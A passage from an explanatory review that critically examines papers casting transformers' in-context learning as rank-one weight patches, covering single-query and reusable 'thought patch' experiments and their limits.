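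In another experiment, a transformer's patches changed less and less as the context grew, while a recurrent network's kept fluctuating. Dherin and colleagues think this explains why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. But the size of each change depends on how much the new token alters $g$, so the result is mostly another way of saying that attention's output settles down and the recurrent network's doesn't. Softmax attention takes an average, and one more example usually changes an average over a long context very little.

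Goldwaser and colleagues extend the gradient form to Llama-style and Gemma-style blocks, and write that the patches are more than algebraic rearrangements. But they define the loss from the update in the same way. Their steps for the MLP's last matrix also use an activation that depends on the full context, so even the first step requires later tokens in the prompt, which a procedure that learns from tokens as they arrive would not yet have. They are more careful in their list of limitations, where they state that the equivalence does not imply that a transformer carries out this learning algorithm.

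The rank of the patch is also weak evidence, because the smallest matrix change that gives one input a chosen new output always has rank one, whatever the reason for making it. Methods for editing facts in language models also make rank-one changes to MLP weights, and Dherin and colleagues suggest that such edits act on the mechanism the model itself uses to adapt, but the shared rank does little to support this.

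### Patches that work for more than one query

Fine-tuning produces one set of weights for every later question, whereas the exact patch is different for each token. In the two-dimensional example, the first query's patch would have no effect on a second query with the input $(1,-2)$, however much the context should change its answer. A patched model that generates freely has a further problem, because each new token adds keys and values that affect later tokens. Goldwaser and colleagues avoided this by recalculating everything at each step.

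Dherin and colleagues also looked for a single patch that works for many queries. For a fixed context, they calculated the exact patches for up to 100 queries and used least squares to find the matrix that best reproduced their effects. They then tested it on 100 new queries, again with a one-layer transformer and two-dimensional regression. A patch fitted to only a few queries did much worse on new ones. As the number of fitted queries grew, the gap narrowed and the patched model's outputs approached those of the original model with its context. However, 100 queries cover most of the range of possible two-dimensional inputs, which would not be true of text.

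Mazzawi and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to language models in *Transmuting Prompts into Weights*. According to Goldwaser and colleagues, they combine the patches for individual tokens into a reusable "thought patch", which can absorb complex prompts while the model generates several tokens. Reusable patches test the idea that context acts like a change of weights better than single-token patches do, because a patch fitted to one set of queries can fail on others. Even a successful patch would not show whether the model arrives at the change by anything like gradient descent.
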